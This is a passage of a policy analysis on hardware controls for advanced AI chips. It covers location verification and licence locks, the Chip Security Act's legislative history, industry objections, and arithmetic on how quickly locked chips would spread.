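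Governments can also attach conditions to subsidies. The 2022 CHIPS Act subsidises American chip factories, and the Commerce Department can reclaim the money from a company that does certain kinds of joint research or technology licensing with foreign entities of concern. Export Compliance Daily (2023) reports that, before the terms took effect, the department exempted research and licensing already under way when it told a company of its concerns, and dropped a proposed definition of a "significant transaction" as one worth at least $100,000. The Act is a precedent for putting conditions on chip companies, but factory subsidies are a poor way to get locks onto chips, because the designer decides what goes on the chip and Nvidia relies on other companies' factories. A government might do better to subsidise data centres that buy locked chips, though companies that didn't need the money could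 still refuse.

Chips already in data centres would need a firmware update, which the maker has to sign and the owner has to install. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that an update to verify location might cost less than $1 million and take as little as six months. It would also need 100 to 500 trusted servers near major data centres, at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A licence lock would take more work, but the main problem is that owners who plan to evade the rules can keep the old firmware. The maker could deny new software to chips without the update, and a law could make it an offence to run them, but neither would stop someone with a smuggled chip who is content with its current software.

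Some owners might want a lock to deter theft, since a stolen accelerator that won't run without its owner's licence is worth little to a thief. Google already tracks its own AI chips for security, according to two people who spoke to Reuters in 2025. The owner would probably hold the signing key for a voluntary lock, so a regulator would gain no power over the chip, but it would learn how well the locks work and how often they stop honest owners' machines by mistake. A later law could transfer control to a public body if the design allowed the chip's public key to be changed.

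Nvidia has recently moved towards requiring some companies to use a weaker tool that had been voluntary. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require some AI cloud companies outside the US to use the software, so that the Commerce Department could audit which chips they had and where. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as in the one illustrative cluster. It also depends on the customer. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* cites a TechCrunch report that the software sends no data directly to Nvidia and can't identify smuggled chips by itself.

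### From a lock to a location check

The first plan in Congress did include a lock. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported that in May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic representative from Illinois, described a bill that would direct regulators to write two sets of rules. One would track chips to check that they were where their export licences allowed. The other would prevent chips from starting up if they weren't properly licensed under export controls. Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, said much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed. Reuters described the lock as technologically more complex, and Foster said only that it was time to begin discussing how to build one.

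Ten days later, eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced a Senate version. The original text (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export.

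The bill kept the boot lock only as a subject for study. The department would have had a year to assess further mechanisms, including ways to check a chip's workload and "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The assessment had to cover the effect on performance, any new security flaws, and the cost of defeating each method on a large scale. If the Secretary of Commerce found a mechanism appropriate, the department would have had to require it on exported chips within two more years. The department could therefore have required locks on these chips without another vote in Congress. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft that bans features that could disable a chip without due process, but the text introduced in the House contains no such ban.

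On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to none, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared its deadlines with the original ones:

| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement on exported chips | Location verification within 180 days | A mechanism that reliably shows whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, within one year |
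| Rules for reporting diversion and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms, if the Secretary finds them appropriate | The department must require them within two more years | The department may require them within two more years |

Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, suspects that the chip industry pressed for the longer deadlines. Bill Huizenga, the Republican who introduced the House bill, said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that it had benefited from industry feedback. This fits her suspicion but doesn't confirm it. If the committee version had become law in December 2026, the first requirement would have been due by December 2027. Stronger mechanisms might not have arrived until December 2030, if at all.

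The list of acceptable mechanisms matters as much as the dates. Under the committee version, the Commerce Department chooses from options that include periodic audits of the buyer's site. If it relied on audits alone, exporters could comply without changing the chips. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, points out that audits suit sites with no outside connection. But Rehman notes that "periodic" audits needn't be random, so an owner who knew the date could move incriminating equipment beforehand.

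The bill's sponsors tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. But in 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House backing, that got a different chip measure removed from that year's bill. The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* quotes a supporter of the Chip Security Act who described the White House as the remaining hurdle.

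The company Megaspeed is under criminal investigation over alleged chip smuggling and says it obeys export law. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised to work to keep the chip provisions in the defence bill. The administration had commented on other chip measures without endorsing them.

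In early December, Maggie Eastland reported in Business Standard that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval congressional leaders needed to include the Chip Security Act in the final package. Her sources said the act had changed little. She wrote that it would require the Commerce Department to mandate a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism on advanced AI chips sent abroad. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, so the deadlines and accepted mechanisms could still differ from those in the committee's version. Both chambers still had to pass the package, and the president had to sign it.

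### The dispute over feasibility

The sponsors said from the start that the necessary technology existed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Foster says Nvidia took a different view in private. He told MIT Technology Review, in an interview published on 12 November 2026, that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) and Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relay the interview. They add that, according to Foster, Nvidia put nothing in writing, and that the company didn't respond when the magazine asked about his account.

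One sponsor's memory of private conversations is weak evidence by itself, but Nvidia has since told foreign cloud companies to use software that verifies location, which suggests the task is possible. The Center for AI Safety also notes that Nvidia had called software-based verification "technically feasible to develop", and that prototypes work on the H100. According to Infobae, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, concluded in September 2026 that having chips signal their position was also the cheapest way to comply.

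The industry has a better argument about scale. A prototype on a few cooperative machines doesn't show how well a system would work on millions of chips, or against owners who try to fool it. The trade associations therefore want the system validated at global scale before any requirement takes effect. The Center for AI Safety calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can test tracking around the world without first deploying it. Starting with one region or one model of chip would be an obvious compromise.

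Showing that a chip's location can be verified doesn't show that a licence lock can stop the chip from working. Infobae points out that the Chip Security Act would let officials locate chips but not disable any that smugglers had diverted.

Foster has announced a stricter proposal for 2027 that would return to his original idea. It would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before going online. He will have a friendlier Congress by then, but the president could still veto the bill.

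The proposal's details will determine whether it can be used to monitor, approve and shut off large training runs. If a chip checks its licence only when it starts up, an owner could start it once and leave it running for all 145 days of the illustrative run. A regulator could stop the run only if the licence also had an expiry date or a limit on computation, and the chip kept checking it while running. The law would also have to cover chips in American data centres. Foster's 2025 plan tied the boot lock to export controls, so it would not have covered them.

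### The case against locks

Nvidia opposes locks on principle as well as because of their cost. In August 2025 it published a statement in English and Chinese saying that its chips contained no kill switches, backdoors or spyware. It urged US policymakers to drop proposals for tracking or disabling chips through hardware, which it called a "gift to hackers and hostile actors", according to 3DTested's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Nvidia argues that any way for an authorised outsider to stop a chip is a permanent weakness that an unauthorised one might find. Hospitals, banks and power companies that used the same chips would share the weakness.

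Supporters of the Chip Security Act can easily answer Nvidia's objection, because a location check needs neither a kill switch nor a secret way into the chip. Supporters of chip licences can't give the same answer, because a licence lock is a kind of kill switch, even if its designers publish every detail of it. They can fairly reply that the lock gives nobody access to the owner's data, but someone who blocked licence renewals could still stop chips on a large scale. The objection is therefore quite strong on interruptions to service but much weaker on spying.

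Shortly before Nvidia's statement, China's cyber regulator raised the same fear when it questioned the company about the H20, a chip that the US had recently approved for sale to China. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator as saying that American experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips could track their location and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied having any backdoor, but members of Congress were openly discussing location tracking and boot locks at the time. If chips had a lock that worked by American permission, Nvidia would be openly selling the kind of control it now denies, and a foreign government could reasonably refuse to depend on those chips.

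In July 2025 several trade groups, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the tracking requirements were "burdensome" and might cost too much and still fail to achieve their goals. Critics also predict that foreign buyers will switch to chips without such features. If enough of them did, American companies would lose sales, Chinese manufacturers would gain the money and experience to improve, and fewer of the world's chips would be under any control.

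The most direct reply is that buyers have no better chips to turn to. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Transformer in 2025 that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were far better than anything China could make. Huawei, the leading Chinese alternative, was well behind in quality and scale. Even the B30A, a chip Nvidia was reportedly considering for China with about half the performance of its best model, would have outperformed any chip then available there.

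What Chinese buyers do is even better evidence, since they have more reason than anyone to avoid American hardware. A Financial Times investigation that Transformer cites found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. Other Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Both groups go to considerable trouble and expense to get American chips, which suggests that Chinese ones aren't yet a good substitute. (Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that diversion was insignificant, a drop in the ocean next to China's existing capacity. A document on the Senate Banking Committee's website cites two federal smuggling cases in discussing Huang's public claim that there was no evidence of diversion.)

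Locks also couldn't reduce Nvidia's sales in China by much, because it has already lost most of them. China provided $17 billion of its revenue in the year to January 2025, about 13% of the total. By late 2026 it was telling investors to expect nothing from China, although it had sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to the region in the previous three months. The customers it could now lose are in places such as the Gulf, Southeast Asia and Europe. A mandate covering every American chip designer would at least prevent those customers from switching to another American company for an unlocked chip.

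This reply will probably weaken with time. The comparisons of Chinese and American chips date from 2025, when Chinese companies reportedly planned to triple their AI chip output the following year, and new chips with built-in locks might not go on sale before the end of the decade. The Match Act, part of the same defence package, would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. This could slow Chinese manufacturers and so make it safer to require locks. Buyers who mainly fear being cut off by Washington might also accept a lock if several governments shared the signing keys.

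Supporters can also offer buyers easier access to chips in return. The 2025 text of the Chip Security Act suggests that better security could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to more countries. This is an incentive for Nvidia and for buyers who can't get enough chips, but only if the government does relax the controls. If it required the locks and kept the export limits, buyers would have good reason to buy elsewhere.

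### How quickly locks would spread

Even a strict mandate would begin with almost no coverage, because every chip already in use would be unlocked. Suppose that makers start selling locked chips in year 3 of the effort, that every new chip has a lock, and, to keep the arithmetic easy, that the world's installed AI computing power doubles each year. If there is one unit of computing power when sales start, all of it unlocked, there are two units after a year, one of them locked. After three years of sales there are eight units, of which seven, or about 88%, are locked.

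If the total multiplies by g each year, the locked share after n years is 1 − 1/gⁿ. Changing the assumptions gives quite different results:

| Assumption | When sales begin | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every new chip has a lock | 0% | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| Total grows by only 50% a year | 0% | 33% | 56% | 70% |
| 80% of new computing power has a lock | 0% | 40% | 60% | 70% |
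| Only exports have locks, and half of new computing power is exported | 0% | 25% | 38% | 44% |
| Every new chip has a lock, and a firmware update locks half of the old computing power | 50% | 75% | 88% | 94% |

The row for 80% could describe a world in which a fifth of new computing power comes from foreign makers whose chips have no locks. After three years, unlocked computing power would be 2.4 times its original size. If only exported chips had locks, it would be 4.5 times its original size, and the locked share could never exceed half. Requiring locks only on exports could therefore make smuggling much harder and still leave most of the world's AI computing outside the system.

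Each year of delay in selling locked chips also doubles the amount of computing power that will never have a built-in lock, as long as total computing power doubles each year. Buyers could add to this amount by stockpiling unlocked chips once they knew a requirement was coming. A firmware update for chips already sold would help more than its weak security suggests, because it could cover some of the computing power that a mandate on new chips misses. Updating half of the old chips would halve the unlocked share in every later year.

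### What unlocked chips could still do

Even when most of the world's computing power is locked, a large amount could remain outside the regime. Suppose the unlocked chips were equivalent to 10 million H100s when locked chips went on sale. If none wore out, then three years later, when 88% of the world's computing power was locked, they would still be enough for 100 clusters the size of the illustrative one.

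Keeping up with the largest developers using unlocked chips would be difficult, however. If the largest runs kept growing fourfold a year, they would be 64 times as large after three years. Completing such a run within 145 days would take 6.4 million H100s, nearly two thirds of the unlocked stock. No secret project could plausibly gather that many. By then, a developer that wanted to lead the field would almost certainly need new chips, and therefore licences.

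Smaller projects could still use the old chips. Training DeepSeek's base model for R1 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which 2,000 H100s could do in about 48 days at 40% utilisation. Better algorithms would also keep making the old chips more useful. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 23 in three years. A developer could then match the result of today's illustrative run with some 4,400 H100s instead of 100,000. If a model at that level was already dangerous, locks on new chips would come too late to stop others from training one, although they could still prevent much larger runs.

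Unlocked chips could also keep running copies of finished models. Foreign chips are a further problem because their number keeps growing, while old American chips gradually fail. A government that made its own accelerators could train any model those chips could handle without outside approval. American export rules can slow its chip production, but putting locks on its chips would require an agreement with that government.

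Renting is easier to control if the rented chips have locks. A location check can't detect a Chinese company using Nvidia chips in Malaysia over the internet, because the chips are where they should be. But a key-holder could refuse to renew the chips' licences unless the data centre identified its large customers. Congress and the Commerce Department are trying to control remote access by regulating the data centres directly. This also works for chips without locks, but it depends on foreign companies obeying the rules.

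For old chips, a regulator would mostly have to rely on knowing who has them. The committee version of the Chip Security Act lets the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory, partly because it could be used for verification under a future treaty. Inspectors could use the record to look for missing chips, and governments could use it to offer owners locked chips in exchange for their old ones, but it couldn't stop a chip from working. A similar record would be needed for chips that never leave the United States, since the Act doesn't cover them.
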